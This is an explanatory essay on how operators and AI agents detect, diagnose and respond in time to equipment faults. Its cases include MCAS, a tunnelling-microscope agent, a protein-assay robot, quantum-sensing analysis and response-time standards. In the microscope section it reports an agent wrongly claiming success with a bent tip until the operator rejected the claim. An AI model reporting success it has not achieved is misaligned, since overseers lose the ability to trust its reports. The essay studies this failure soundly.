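The evening before the Lion Air crash, another crew flew the same aircraft with the same bad sensor and found the fault. The captain compared his instruments with the first officer's and with the standby set, and concluded that his own were wrong. The first officer felt that the control column had become too heavy. The crew switched off the electric motor that moved the tail, and reached Jakarta. But their written report left out important details, including that they had switched off the motor, so the mechanics and the next crew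 knew less about the fault than they could have.

The next crew did not find the same remedy. The Ethiopian pilots switched the motor off but were flying too fast to move the tail by hand. Human perception of a fault therefore helped on one of the three flights. The Lion Air crews were at a disadvantage, however, because Boeing had left MCAS out of the flight manuals and they did not know that it existed.

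In the corrected design, which the US Federal Aviation Administration approved in 2020, MCAS compares both sensors and does not act if they differ by more than 5.5 degrees. A difference between two sensors does not show which is right, so the safe response is to do nothing. That works for MCAS because pilots can fly without it, but it would not work for a pump that has to keep a furnace cool.

A controller with three sensors can follow the two that agree, but it will be misled if those two have failed in the same way. On an Airbus A320 that crashed near Perpignan in 2008, water had frozen inside two of the three angle-of-attack sensors, and they were stuck at almost the same value. The French investigation found that the flight computers rejected the third sensor, which was working. Extra sensors provide much less protection when one cause can disable several of them.

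### What people notice beside the machine

A field operator on a round can notice signs that a small machine may have no instruments to measure. A pump drawing in too little water can sound as if gravel were passing through it. Overheated motor insulation has a distinctive smell. The operator can feel heat and roughness by putting a hand near a bearing housing, and can use a torch to spot oil on the floor below a seal. The operator can also look for more evidence by walking round the pump, wiping a dirty gauge, or tapping one whose needle may have stuck.

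Shoshana Zuboff's *In the Age of the Smart Machine* (1988) records what workers felt they had lost when computerisation moved them from the machinery into control rooms. One said he used to judge a boiler by its sound and the colour of its fire, but now had only numbers to look at. He was afraid of the boiler and felt he should be closer to it. These interviews are good evidence of what people used to perceive, but they don't show whether the boiler ran worse after the move.

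Operators in control rooms try to recover some of this information. In *There Is More to Monitoring a Nuclear Power Plant than Meets the Eye*, Mumaw, Roth, Vicente and colleagues (2000) observed operators at work and found that they did far more than watch displays. For example, they adjusted alarm limits so that a change they cared about would stand out, and they asked field operators to check equipment. Control room operators can therefore learn by telephone what people in the field perceive.

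An operator who supervises an unstaffed site from another city sees and hears only part of it, through cameras and microphones, and cannot smell it or feel its heat and vibration. This operator is in much the same position as the distant supervisor in the restart example, unless they understand the machine better than the AI does.

Even on site, an operator's senses have limits. Hydrogen sulphide, a poisonous gas found in refineries and sewers, smells of rotten eggs at low concentrations but can deaden the sense of smell at about 100 parts per million, when it is much more dangerous. Ear protection muffles the sound of a grinding bearing. Operators also have to be present to notice a problem, so if one passes a pump every four hours, a leak that starts at a random moment goes unseen for two hours on average.

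### Machines that listen, feel and read gauges

Instruments can detect a damaged bearing long before anyone hears it. The rate at which the balls strike a pit in the outer ring follows from the bearing's dimensions. In the simplest case, where the load presses straight across the shaft, it is

f = (n/2) × s × (1 − d/D)

where n is the number of balls, s the number of shaft turns a second, d the diameter of a ball and D the diameter of the circle on which the balls' centres travel. With 9 balls, 25 turns a second and d/D equal to 0.2, the result is 4.5 × 25 × 0.8, which gives the 90 knocks a second in the pump example.

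Each knock makes the metal housing ring briefly at a much higher frequency. A program can isolate this ringing, trace how its strength rises and falls, and look for a pattern that repeats 90 times a second. Such a pattern is strong evidence of a pit in the outer ring, and the program can detect it while the pump still sounds normal to a person.

Companies have begun to put language models on top of such methods. *Seuraava askel ennakoivassa kunnossapidossa on tekoälyinsinööri*, an article in the Finnish electronics publication ETN, describes a system from the start-up Rotomate. Conventional signal processing and fixed rules analyse the vibration. AI agents then combine the results with the manufacturers' maintenance documents and write a diagnosis and a repair recommendation, which a person has to confirm. The company's chief executive, Mikko Kuusisto, says that factories already have plenty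 of data but are short of human attention. The division of labour is sensible because the language model doesn't have to find the knocks itself. But the account comes from the vendor, and the article gives no rate of missed faults or false alarms.

Published accuracy figures can also overstate how well a model detects faults. Many studies have trained models on recordings of damaged bearings from Case Western Reserve University in Ohio and reported accuracy close to 100 per cent. Hendriks, Dumond and Knox (2022), in *Towards Better Benchmarking Using the CWRU Bearing Fault Dataset*, pointed out that these studies often used recordings of the same bearings for training and testing, so a model could succeed by recognising an individual bearing rather than its damage. When the researchers used different bearings for training and testing, accuracy fell sharply.

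Systems do much less well when they have to listen to an unfamiliar machine. In one task of DCASE, an annual research competition, entrants receive only normal recordings of a new type of machine and have to pick out abnormal ones. This is closer to the position of a plant that has just bought a pump and has never recorded it failing. The score combines how reliably a system ranks abnormal recordings above normal ones with how reliably it does so when few false alarms are allowed. Guessing scores about 50 per cent, and the winning entry in 2024 scored about 66. The competition doesn't test experienced operators on the same recordings, so it can't show whether they would do better.

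Walking robots already carry cameras, microphones and thermal imagers on inspection rounds, but AI models can struggle to read a gauge from a picture. In MeasureBench, a 2025 test of general-purpose models on pictures of measuring instruments, the best model read fewer than a third of the real-world images correctly. The models could usually read the printed numbers but often misjudged where the pointer was, and so gave confident explanations of wrong values. Newer models probably do better, and a program built for one known gauge has an easier task than a general model that must read any dial. If the needle is stuck, even an accurate reading gives the wrong value, though a robot with a thermal camera might notice that the pipe behind the gauge is hotter than the dial indicates.

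When a model interprets the signals, its errors add to those of the instruments. Olle Penttinen of RISE argues that AI models need validation just as measuring instruments need calibration, and that engineers should work out how much each source of error contributes to the total. For example, if the sensor and the model have independent random errors of 3°C and 4°C, the combined error is 5°C (the square root of 3² + 4²). This formula doesn't apply to a drifting sensor, because its error grows in one direction rather than varying randomly.

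More sensors also mean more sensor faults. If a plant has 1,000 instruments and each fails once in 50 years, it can expect 20 failures a year. Suppose half of these are obvious at once and the other half produce believable but wrong readings for three months before anyone finds them. On average, two or three instruments would then have undetected faults at any moment. An AI controller for such a plant must be able to work with some false readings, because the plant would hardly ever run if it had to wait until every sensor was correct.

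## Diagnosing a danger from incomplete evidence

Correct readings still need interpretation. An operator or an AI controller has to notice that something is abnormal, list the possible causes, choose a test that distinguishes between them, and decide whether to keep the machine running. In several 2026 experiments, language-model agents noticed that something was abnormal but failed to list the possible causes.

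Suppose the tank's pump is turning at its usual speed, but the flow meter shows 30 per cent less water than usual. At least three causes could explain this, and they predict different readings elsewhere:

| Possible cause | How fast the tank fills | Pressure at the pump's inlet | Motor current |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty flow meter | Normal | Normal | Normal |
| Worn impeller (the wheel that drives the water) | Slow | Normal or slightly high | Usually low |
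| Blocked strainer at the inlet | Slow | Low | Usually low |

The pump can keep running with a faulty meter, and a worn impeller can usually wait for a planned repair. A blocked strainer can starve the pump of water and ruin it, so the operator should stop the pump. Inlet pressure can distinguish a blocked strainer from a worn impeller, but motor current can't, because both faults usually lower it.

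Suppose the operator first gives the meter a 50 per cent chance of being the cause, the strainer 30 per cent and the impeller 20 per cent. The inlet pressure reads low 90 per cent of the time when the strainer is blocked and 10 per cent of the time otherwise. After a low reading, the chance of a blocked strainer is 0.27 / (0.27 + 0.05 + 0.02), or about 79 per cent, and the operator stops the pump.

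A controller whose list of causes omitted the strainer would start with a 71 per cent probability for the meter and 29 per cent for the impeller. A low inlet pressure is equally unlikely under both, so the reading leaves those figures unchanged and the pump keeps running. More evidence can't point the controller to the strainer, because a cause missing from the list has no probability to raise. The only clue to the omission is that the reading was unlikely under both listed causes. Repeated readings of this kind suggest that the list is incomplete.

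### A microscope tip that nobody can see

In *Unmodeled states and uncertain action outcomes in agentic scanning tunneling microscopy*, Cheng, Xu and colleagues (2026) let language models operate a scanning tunnelling microscope at Boston College. The instrument can show individual atoms, and operating it gave the agents a demanding version of the problem of diagnosing danger from incomplete evidence.

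The microscope holds a sharp metal tip less than a nanometre above a sample and applies a small voltage. Electrons cross the gap, and the current changes roughly tenfold when the gap changes by a tenth of a nanometre. As the tip scans, a control loop raises and lowers it to keep the current constant. The record of those movements becomes an image of the surface.

The image depends on the few atoms at the end of the tip. If two points stick out, every feature appears twice, and a loose cluster of atoms produces streaks. The operator can read the voltage, current and scan settings, but the shape of the tip's end is a hidden state that the operator has to infer from the images. This is difficult because a dirty surface can also cause streaks.

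Operators therefore "condition" the tip before taking measurements. They apply voltage pulses or press it repeatedly into the surface until the images become sharp, which can take hours. Nobody can predict what a single attempt will do. In one run, an agent applied the same 5-volt, one-millisecond pulse twice. The first pulse left the tip with several competing points, and the second sharpened it.

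The agents used a program called Quailbot, which lets a model read, set or gradually change a value, or trigger a named action. The program checks each command against a list of what the operator has allowed. After every action that changes the instrument, it automatically returns the measurements the operator has linked to that action, such as a new image.

A human expert first trained the agent as an apprentice, teaching it how to pulse and shake the tip and how to tell a dirty surface from a bad tip. At first the agent needed permission for each action, and later it worked more freely. It kept written notes on what it learned, 40 by the end. In one, it wrote that a certain sequence of movements was safe on this sample but dangerous on another. In its final training run the agent produced a good tip, but the expert had to step in twice, once to correct a command that changed a setting gradually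 and so made each shake last far longer than the agent had planned.

### Two unaided successes and one failure

The researchers then deliberately spoiled a tip and gave the agent only a task description. The agent finished in 70.8 minutes. It chose a much gentler shake than the expert had taught, and set the parameter that governs how fast the tip reacts to a tenth of the expert's value. When an image showed a bump rising towards the tip, the agent pulled the tip back instead of continuing the scan. When it found debris in an area that should have been clean, it moved farther away in larger steps.

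An expert checked the result, so the success doesn't rest on the agent's own report. The researchers also scored each image by how clearly the regular pattern of atoms stood out. They converted the image into its component frequencies, found the four peaks that the crystal should produce, and calculated

score = average of (S − B) / D

where S is the strength of a peak, B the typical background around it and D the typical variation in that background. The score rose from 20.7 to 295.4.

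The second unaided success used a different model, Claude Opus 5, and a different tip, and took 116 minutes of active operation. By then the microscope's coarse positioner, which carries the tip to a new area in small steps, had jammed, and the task description stated this. The agent moved the tip in four stages of 200 to 500 steps and checked the result after each. In the earlier run, when the positioner worked, every move was longer than a thousand steps. The final score was 79.5, which was low for a success but well above the starting images' scores of 20.7 to 41.6.

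GPT-5.4 mini, which the researchers chose as a weaker model, received the same description and failed. It began with moves of 200 and 500 steps but then repeatedly ordered 1,000 to 3,000, and its log showed no other adjustment to the jam. It had been given the cause of the trouble but didn't work out what followed from it. Each model had only one run, so some of the difference between the two could be luck.

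### Noticing a fault without finding its cause

In other runs, the agents encountered faults nobody had told them about. In one, the operator deliberately bent a tip and loaded it into the microscope. The agent first reported that it could see the atomic pattern, but the operator rejected the claim. Without that check, the run would have ended with the agent reporting success despite a useless tip.

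The agent continued and found that the current kept jumping to 3 nanoamps, at least ten times the value set for most of the study's images. Such a jump usually means that the tip has touched the surface. But these jumps occurred over smooth areas, not over the scattered debris, where a collision would be more likely. The agent proposed that a persistent second point on the tip was responsible. It never suggested that the whole tip was bent, and it stopped after trying every procedure it had.

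The human operator then took over and also failed to restore the tip, reaching a score of 46.0 with the atomic pattern visible in only one direction. This failure shows how hard such a tip is to recover. But the operator had bent the tip and already knew the cause, so the attempt gives little evidence of whether an expert who didn't know about the bend would have recognised it from the same images. Cheng and colleagues also caution that the readings may not have been enough to identify a bent tip. The agent's explanation may have been partly right, since a bend can bring another part of the metal close to the surface.

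The operator fitted a straight tip, and another run began. Over 222 minutes, the agent conditioned the tip and moved many times, but every area it could reach was full of impurities, so it stopped and recommended replacing or reshaping the tip. Instead, the operator turned the sample holder 120 degrees by hand, which exposed a fresh part of the surface. The agent then finished in 29 minutes with a single mild shake, so the tip had probably been almost good enough. A new tip would have taken time and left the dirty surface in place.

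The software could not turn the holder, and neither the agent's training nor its notes mentioned that anyone could. An agent in that position can't carry out the remedy, but it can still ask for a different part of the sample. This agent seems to have misjudged whether the tip or the surface was the obstacle.

The positioner jam had also misled an agent when it first occurred, before anyone disclosed it. The agent noticed that the images were abnormal and guessed that the tip had travelled off the crystal and onto the glue that held it, so it ordered longer moves. This was risky because a positioner that suddenly comes free during a long move can carry the tip much farther than intended. The agent later recognised that its record showed how many steps it had ordered, not how far the tip had moved, but it still didn't diagnose the jam.

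The operator then told the agent about the jam and raised the positioner's drive voltage from 170 to 180 volts, a common remedy that the agent wasn't allowed to use for safety reasons. The agent ordered three more moves of 2,000 steps each. The researchers later compared impurities visible in the images before and after, and worked out that these 6,000 steps had moved the tip by about 6.5 nanometres. The agent still eventually produced a good tip.

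That comparison separates two possible causes. The old impurities would have vanished from view if the tip had left the crystal, but they reappeared slightly shifted, as they would if the positioner had barely moved. The agent's own images could support this test at this stage, although they may have been less clear earlier in the run.

These cases come from one microscope and one material, and each fault arose in only one or two runs, so they can't give a failure rate. They do document well how the agents went wrong. Cheng and colleagues point out that the agents explained new faults with causes they had learned in training, such as extra points on the tip, a dirty surface or a move onto the glue. Those causes did not include a bent tip or a jammed positioner.

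### When the test makes the fault worse

A wrong diagnosis can also lead to a harmful test. Genentech, a biotechnology company, let Claude run a standard measurement of a sample's protein content using a liquid-handling robot, a robotic arm and an optical reader. The trial was an early use of the Model Hardware Standard, a specification for connecting AI agents to physical devices. Anthropic, Claude's developer, opened a preview of the standard in August 2026.

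*Model Hardware Standard*, a summary by the Italian IT company noze of accounts published by the trial partners, describes a trial in which Claude had to find the best speed for drawing up and releasing each of two liquids. It settled on about 140 microlitres a second for water and 10 for a protein solution, and Genentech's experts judged both values reasonable. Claude also recovered without help when the robot failed to pick up a pipette tip or to detect liquid.

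Bubbles were harder to diagnose. They form easily in thick protein solutions, where they distort the volume the robot draws up, cause its level sensors to misread and spoil the final optical reading. When a bubble caused an error, Claude tried again in the same well with different settings, which stirred the liquid and made more bubbles. Anthropic says researchers had to guide Claude to recognise these errors as physical failures, not software bugs.

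Retrying is a sensible first test in software. A repeated request usually leaves a database unchanged, so a second failure suggests that the fault is permanent. On physical equipment, the first attempt may have changed the conditions for the second. If the motor on the tank's pump trips on overheating and the controller restarts it to see whether the fault was temporary, the start heats the windings further and makes the next attempt more dangerous.

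The researchers told Claude that bubbles were the cause and that it should move to a clean well and mix less. Claude followed this advice for the rest of the run, and the lesson then became part of its reusable instructions. Because the researchers supplied the remedy along with the cause, the trial doesn't show whether knowing the cause alone would have been enough for Claude to respond correctly.

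Anthropic says Claude made the error because its physical reasoning is limited, as it learns about the physical world through text and images. This is a frank admission from a company promoting the product, but neither Anthropic nor noze says how many such errors occurred or whether Claude had a camera view of the well.

The camera could matter a great deal, because a picture of foam in a tube gives an agent much more information than an error message that reports only a wrong volume. At Tetsuwan Scientific, another partner in the preview, a camera detected bubbles in a tube that a robotic arm was holding. The system looked for other connected devices and proposed to staff that the tube be spun gently in a centrifuge. It is unclear from noze's summary how much of this response the company had programmed in advance.

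### A cause that the data already contained

An agent can have all the evidence it needs and still fail to think of the right explanation. *Agentic AI for Scientific Reasoning in Autonomous Quantum Sensing Experiments* (Isogawa, Okabe and colleagues, 2026) describes such a case from a laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, where an agent based on GPT-5.5 ran experiments on tiny defects in diamond that act as magnetic sensors.

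Each defect gives off less light when exposed to microwaves at a particular frequency, its resonance. The agent first found the resonance by trying a range of frequencies and looking for the dip in light. It then applied two microwave pulses, varying the delay between them. As the delay grows, the signal rises and falls at a rate equal to the difference between the microwave frequency and the resonance. Experimenters choose that difference. If they choose 1.5 megahertz, for example, but the calibrated resonance is wrong by 0.5 megahertz, the signal oscillates at 1.0 or 2.0 megahertz instead, which complicates the search for other effects such as the magnetism of a nearby carbon nucleus.

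The agent's error came partly from a warning in its written guidance that a curve can fit the data well even when there is no resonance. The agent applied this warning too broadly and stopped using the fitted curve to locate the centre of the dip. It used the lowest measured point instead, which can lie some way from the true centre because the measurements are spaced apart. Based on a later scan, it shifted the microwave frequency by 0.6 megahertz, a large correction compared with a chosen difference of 1.0 or 1.5 megahertz. It did not connect this correction with the puzzling oscillations.

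A person then advised the agent to consider a leftover calibration error. The agent reanalysed the same data and found a plausible sign of a carbon nucleus, which its first analysis had not supported. The finding was tentative because it depended on the assumed error. But the first analysis had clearly lacked a useful idea, which the person supplied without adding a sensor.

To see how often models would find this cause on their own, the researchers reconstructed the project's files as they were after each of five measurements. They asked three models to analyse the latest measurement and recommend what to do next, with no hint about calibration. Each model tried each of the five points 20 times at each of four levels of reasoning effort. At each model's best level, GPT-5.4 named the calibration error in 20 of 100 attempts, GPT-5.5 in 34 and GPT-5.6 Sol in 55.

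Successive models improved rapidly, but none named the error in any attempt at the fourth point. Many answers noted that the signal moved when the chosen difference changed, as it should, but left the remaining discrepancy unexplained. An answer had to name the calibration error to pass, but it could offer it as just one plausible explanation, and wrong explanations alongside it were not penalized.

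A second test shows why that leniency matters. The models were given 96 scans, 24 of which contained a resonance, and asked whether each scan contained one. When they had little information beyond the data and the pulse settings, more reasoning produced more false alarms. GPT-5.5 reported a resonance in 15 per cent of the empty scans at the lowest effort and 53 per cent at the highest. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 27 and 45 per cent. The newer models, which had been better at suggesting the missing cause, were also more likely to report a resonance where there was none.

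The models then received some facts about the apparatus and had to calculate how large a real dip should be before answering. With the calculation, the false-alarm rate was between 0 and 3.7 per cent for every model and setting. GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol still recognised every real resonance, while GPT-5.4 missed between 3 and 7 out of 72, depending on the effort. GPT-5.5 also did well without the calculation when it received all 96 scans at once. At the highest effort, its false alarms fell from 115 to 3 out of 216. Comparing scans probably let it see how large the real dips were.

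An operator who has watched one pump for years has a similar basis for comparison. The results suggest that controllers should let the model propose many causes, then make it calculate how each would change the readings. For the pump, this means calculating how far a blocked strainer would lower the inlet pressure and checking the gauge against that figure. Isogawa and colleagues similarly recommend that the model form hypotheses and that tested analysis tools handle routine judgements.

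### Testing a remedy in simulation

With simulation, this idea applies to remedies as well as causes, because a program can try an action on a model of the plant before anyone tries it on the real one. In *From Detection to Action*, Vyas, Gill and colleagues (2026) built such a system for plants that have already developed a fault.

Conventional software monitors the readings and reports a fault. One language-model agent then chooses a safer operating state from a map of the plant's permitted states, and another chooses the valves, pumps or setpoints to reach it. A simulation of the faulty plant tests those actions. Fixed checks reject the plan if it violates a limit or an interlock, or takes too long to work. The agents receive the reason for the rejection and try again. If they can't produce an acceptable plan in time, a separate safety system takes over.

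The researchers tested two small models, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 mini, on two simulated plants. One was a copy of a mixing unit at Helmut Schmidt University in Hamburg, with four tanks, a main pump and a bypass pump. Its faults were a clog, a leak, a failed pump, a weakened pump and a faulty sensor. The other was a chemical reactor with a cooling jacket. Its faults were a fouled heat-transfer surface, a weakened pump and a cooling valve stuck almost closed.

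| Simulated plant | GPT-4.1 mini | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|
| Mixing unit | 60 of 60 runs | 51 of 60 runs |
| Reactor | 28 of 30 runs | 23 of 30 runs |

The itemised results for the mixing unit cover only 50 runs per model, ten for each fault. One model succeeded in all 50 and the other in 41. The other ten runs per model may have had no fault, in which case the weaker model's success rate with actual faults would be 82 per cent instead of 85.

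GPT-4o mini never left out a pump or valve that a plan needed. Its errors with the weakened pump came from switching on extra equipment, including the main pump that the plan was meant to avoid. With the cooling valve stuck, it succeeded in 4 of 10 runs, and the other six failed despite rejection messages. GPT-4.1 mini succeeded in all 10, after about two rejections on average. A run in the reactor tests failed when the agents used up their attempts, and the fallback could still keep the plant operating.

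When the reactor's heat-transfer surface became fouled, one successful plan was to reduce the inflow of chemicals, which made the reaction produce less heat but also lowered output. An experienced operator might well do the same.

These results are encouraging for choosing a remedy, and both models were old by 2026. But the tests skipped the step at which the microscope agents had failed. Vyas and colleagues assumed that the monitoring software had already located the fault correctly, and they acknowledge that their simulation can only check plans against faults modelled in advance.

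A simulation can therefore approve a harmful action if the diagnosis is wrong. Suppose the controller of the tank's pump attributes the low flow to a worn impeller and proposes running the motor faster. In a simulation with a worn impeller, the flow recovers and every check passes. But the real pump has a blocked strainer, so the extra speed lowers the inlet pressure further and may destroy the pump. A more cautious check would simulate the action under every plausible cause and reject it if it led to serious damage in any of them. This would catch the danger here, provided the causes simulated included a blocked strainer.

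### What better models would cure

Better models should help most when the data already contain the evidence but the agent hasn't thought of the cause. The calibration error is the clearest case, because the agent found it in existing data after one piece of advice, and newer models named it more often. The undisclosed jam looks similar. An engineer could also add "the positioner may be stuck" to the agent's notes, but that would only help with future jams, not with other faults nobody had foreseen.

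Missing physical knowledge is probably a smaller part of the problem than it seems. Laboratory workers commonly know that stirring a protein solution makes foam, and this fact surely appears in Claude's training data. Claude seems to have failed to use it when it was relevant, and a more capable model may use such knowledge more reliably. The difficulty was not limited to bubbles, since QuEra, a quantum-computing company in the same preview, reported that Claude could not diagnose physical faults in its laser equipment.

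Even a better model can't tell a bent tip from one with a persistent second point if both produce the same images and currents, just as it couldn't tell apart the two bearings with identical readings. A photograph taken before loading would show whether the tip was bent, since the difference is obvious in the researchers' own photographs of a bent and a straight tip. The agents in RISE's simulated kiln may have faced the same problem with the drifting humidity sensor, if they had no second reading to compare with the first. Even with a perfect diagnosis of the dirty sample, somebody would still have had to turn the holder by hand.

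How many failures each explanation accounts for remains uncertain. Researchers could test this by giving the same records to human experts who don't know the cause, and by giving some agents an extra sensor. If the experts succeeded with the original records, the agents had enough evidence. If the experts also failed but the agents with the extra sensor succeeded, missing data probably caused the agents' failures. None of these studies made both comparisons, so they can't establish that a human expert with the same readings would have done better.

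An agent can sometimes make a safe decision without a diagnosis. With the bent tip and the dirty sample, the agents didn't find the cause but still stopped when their procedures gave no further steps. With the undisclosed jam, the agent ordered longer moves based on a guess. Stopping was the better response at the microscope, where leaving the tip idle does little more than delay the work. But if the pump that cools a furnace stops, the furnace may overheat before anyone finishes testing for the cause.

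## How much time there is to judge and act

A correct diagnosis helps only if it comes early enough for someone or something to act on it. Engineers count the available time from the start of the fault. EEMUA's *Process Safety Time*, a glossary entry from a British association of industrial equipment users, takes its definition from the international standard IEC 61508. Process safety time is the period between a failure in the process or its control system and the hazardous event, if the safety function does nothing. An intervention comes in time if

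detection + diagnosis + decision + action + the equipment's own response < process safety time

Equipment responds with a delay, which is easy to forget. A large valve takes time to close, and a hot vessel can keep getting hotter after the heating stops.

### Twelve minutes before a tank overflows

Suppose the inlet valve of a large water tank sticks open. The high-level alarm sounds when the water is 3 metres below the rim, and the level is rising by 0.25 metres a minute, so the tank would overflow in 12 minutes. The operator notices the alarm after 1 minute, takes 5 to work out what is wrong and decide what to do, and needs 4 more to reach a second valve and close it by hand. That makes 10 minutes, which leaves a margin of 2 minutes. If water already in the pipe keeps draining into the tank for another minute, the margin falls to 1 minute.

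The process safety time is longer than 12 minutes, because the fault began before the alarm. If the valve stuck when the water was a metre below the alarm level, 4 minutes passed before the alarm, and the process safety time is 16 minutes. EEMUA's *Alarm Response Time* has a term for this delay between the process becoming abnormal and the alarm. Setting the alarm at a lower level would shorten the delay, but it would also produce more alarms during normal operation.

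If the rate of rise doubles to 0.5 metres a minute, the water reaches the rim in 6 minutes and the operator is 4 minutes late. The plan fails at any rate above 0.3 metres a minute, which is a fifth faster than the original rate. Doubling the inflow can more than double the rate of rise. If the inlet adds 0.75 metres a minute and the outlet removes 0.5, the level rises by 0.25 metres a minute. With twice the inflow, it rises by 1 metre a minute and reaches the rim in 3 minutes instead of 12.

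The operator could also close the valve first and look for the cause afterwards. Without the 5 minutes of diagnosis, the response takes 5 minutes and succeeds even when the level rises at 0.5 metres a minute. This works whenever one action is safe under every plausible cause, and it is a good reason to write down alarm responses in advance. Closing the valve first would be a bad rule if the same pipe also fed something that must not run dry.

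How much margin to leave is a matter of judgement. *Specifying SIF Response Time* (Dearden, 2022) cites a common rule of thumb that an automatic safety function should respond in less than half the process safety time. Half of 16 minutes is 8, so an operator who needs 10 would be too slow even at the original rate of rise. On Kenexis' *Functional Safety Podcast* (2025), a member of the committee behind IEC 61511, the process industry's safety standard, said that people often misuse the term "process safety time". The committee was adding a separate term, "maximum equipment response time", for the limit the equipment must meet.

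### How often people fail when time is short

Human reliability analysis, much of which comes from nuclear power, estimates how often people fail at a task so that engineers can include human error in calculations of a plant's risk. In their *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis* (1983), Swain and Guttmann estimated that a control room team would fail to diagnose a single abnormal event about 1 time in 10 if it had ten minutes, 1 in 100 if it had twenty and 1 in 1,000 if it had thirty. They gave each figure an uncertainty of a factor of ten in either direction, so the true failure rate at ten minutes could be anywhere from 1 per cent to nearly 100.

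A later method, SPAR-H, starts from a basic error probability and multiplies it for bad conditions. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission uses it to assess events at power stations. The basic figure is 1 per cent for diagnosis, which here includes deciding what to do, and 0.1 per cent for a simple action such as pressing a button. The method's 2005 manual multiplies the figure by 10 if there is barely enough time, by 2 for high stress and by 5 for extreme stress. For diagnosis, this gives:

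| Time available | Stress | Chance of error |
|---|---|---|
| Enough | Normal | 1% |
| Enough | High | 2% |
| Barely enough | Normal | 10% |
| Barely enough | High | 20% |
| Barely enough | Extreme | 50% |
| Too little | Any | 100% |

*SPAR-H Step-by-Step Guidance* (Whaley, Kelly and colleagues, 2011) explains how to choose a row. "Enough" means that the average operator has slightly more time than the task requires, as with the 2 minutes in the tank example. When the level rises twice as fast, the margin is negative and the method treats failure as certain. The guidance counts mild stress as normal because it can improve performance. High stress includes situations such as unexpected alarms and a threat to the plant, and extreme stress includes feeling in physical danger. Analysts should not count the same problem twice, so the rows that combine a shortage of time with high stress apply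 only if each independently makes the task harder.

In the tank example, if closing the valve takes 4 of the 12 minutes, the operator has 8 to notice the alarm and diagnose the fault. The chance of failure is more than 1 in 10 on Swain and Guttmann's figures, but about 1 in 100 under SPAR-H. Whaley and colleagues warn that "uncertainty pervades this process" and that analysts can't sharply separate the more generous time categories. According to Hunter, Pan and colleagues at the regulator, the error probabilities in its existing risk models are industry averages, so they may not fit a particular crew.

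A newer method from the US regulator, or NRC, treats running out of time as a separate way to fail. It calculates

P(failure) = 1 − (1 − Pc) × (1 − Pt)

where Pc is the probability that people misread the situation or do the wrong thing, and Pt comes from uncertainty about the time they need and the time they have. Suppose operators at the tank need 10 minutes on average, with a standard deviation of 2 minutes and a normal distribution. About 16 per cent of them would need more than 12 minutes. With Pc at 1 per cent, the overall chance of failure is about 17 per cent, although the average operator finishes with 2 minutes to spare. If training reduced the standard deviation to 1 minute, the chance would fall to about 3 per cent without making the average operator any faster. *Estimating the Contributions to Human Error Probability* (2024), a conference paper published by a US national laboratory,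 makes the same point about nuclear plants: a single estimate of the time required can hide the risk that comes from differences between crews.

Outside the nuclear industry, *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions*, from the UK Health and Safety Executive (HSE), allows an ordinary safety alarm with a human response to count as reducing risk by a factor of up to 10. This means assuming that the sensor, alarm and operator together fail at least once in ten demands. Claiming a larger reduction requires meeting the standard for safety instrumented systems, with the operator as one component. The guidance adds that human reliability methods need expert users and are open to error. A cautious round number seems reasonable, given how far the estimates above disagree.

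### 275 alarms in eleven minutes

These estimates mostly concern one abnormal event with a clear signal. In Swain and Guttmann's model, the chance that an operator fails to respond to a given alarm rises from 1 in 10,000 when it sounds alone to 1 in 4 when more than forty alarms sound close together.

An explosion at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, on 24 July 1994 showed how such a flood affects operators. According to HSE's investigation report, an electrical storm that morning started a fire and disturbed several units. In the unit that cracks heavy oil into lighter products, a valve at the outlet of one vessel was shut, although the control system showed it as open. Liquid kept entering the vessel until it overflowed through the pressure-relief system into a drum meant to catch liquid before gas reached the flare. The drum overfilled, its outlet pipe broke, and about 20 tonnes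 of hydrocarbons escaped and exploded. The accident injured 26 people, none of them seriously, and caused about £48 million in damage.

The explosion came roughly five hours after the first disturbance, so the operators had far more than thirty minutes, the time at which Swain and Guttmann expected a team to fail only once in a thousand times. But they spent much of that time on alarms. In the last eleven minutes, two operators received 275 alarms, or one about every 2.4 seconds. Most of the plant's alarms had high priority, so the priority levels did little to help the operators pick out the ones that mattered.

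HSE's short summary of the case, *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven*, lists other causes too. The control screens gave no overview of the process, the plant and instruments were inadequately maintained, and the company had modified the plant without assessing the possible consequences. Staff also tried to keep the unit running when they should have shut it down. Shutting it down would have been like closing the tank's valve before diagnosing the fault.

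British guidance on alarm rates is now much stricter. EEMUA's Publication 191, which HSE lists among its references, rates an average of less than one alarm every ten minutes in steady operation as very likely to be acceptable, and more than one a minute as very likely to be unacceptable. In the ten minutes after a major upset, fewer than 10 alarms should be manageable and more than 100 is definitely excessive. Even if the two operators at Milford Haven had split the 275 alarms evenly, each would have had more than 100.

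An AI controller would have the advantage of being able to read all 275 alarms in one request without getting tired or frightened. But the alarms would not have revealed the shut valve, which the system displayed as open. To detect it, the controller would have had to notice that liquid was entering the vessel and none was leaving. HSE recommended that control screens show the balance between flow in and flow out, which a conventional program can calculate.

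### How long an AI controller takes

An AI controller's delay has the same parts as an operator's. The reading must first reach the model. If software checks the level once a minute, a change can go undetected for up to a minute, and for half a minute on average. An alarm that starts the agent immediately avoids most of that wait. The model then needs time to answer, each tool call adds more, and a person's approval may add far more than everything else.

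Response time depends on the model and the computer it runs on. *LLM-Powered Agentic AI for 5G/6G Networks* (2026), a survey of AI for mobile networks, gives 200 milliseconds to several seconds for models with 30 to 70 billion parameters on a single high-end graphics processor. The radio control loops it covers run every 10 milliseconds to 1 second, so such a model would often miss the deadline. *LMPVC and Policy Bank* (2025) measured how long a locally run model took to write code for an industrial robot. Across 50 spoken-style commands, each repeated ten times, most took less than 1.5 seconds on average, and the slowest successful one took just over 4 seconds. Two failed commands took longer because the model wrote very long answers, which suggests an agent may be slowest when something has gone wrong.

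An agent usually needs several answers before it acts. In *Tool Use as Action* (2026), agents monitored and controlled functions in the core of a mobile network. Over ten runs, a request took 12.81 seconds on average from arrival to final reply. The agent that inspected the network accounted for 4.50 seconds, of which 3.11 were the model's reasoning. Messages between agents and calls to tools added little, so faster connections would barely help. A tool call can take much longer on physical equipment. For example, an agent that asks for a new microscope image has to wait while the microscope's tip scans the surface.

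*Autonomous Control Leveraging LLMs* (2025) describes tests in which language models controlled a temperature, both on a real apparatus and on a simulated copy. Delays were consistently longer and more variable on the real apparatus. A slow controller can compensate by predicting what state the process will be in when its command arrives, but the models made mistakes in these predictions. One model calculated a future temperature in a single large step instead of many small ones.

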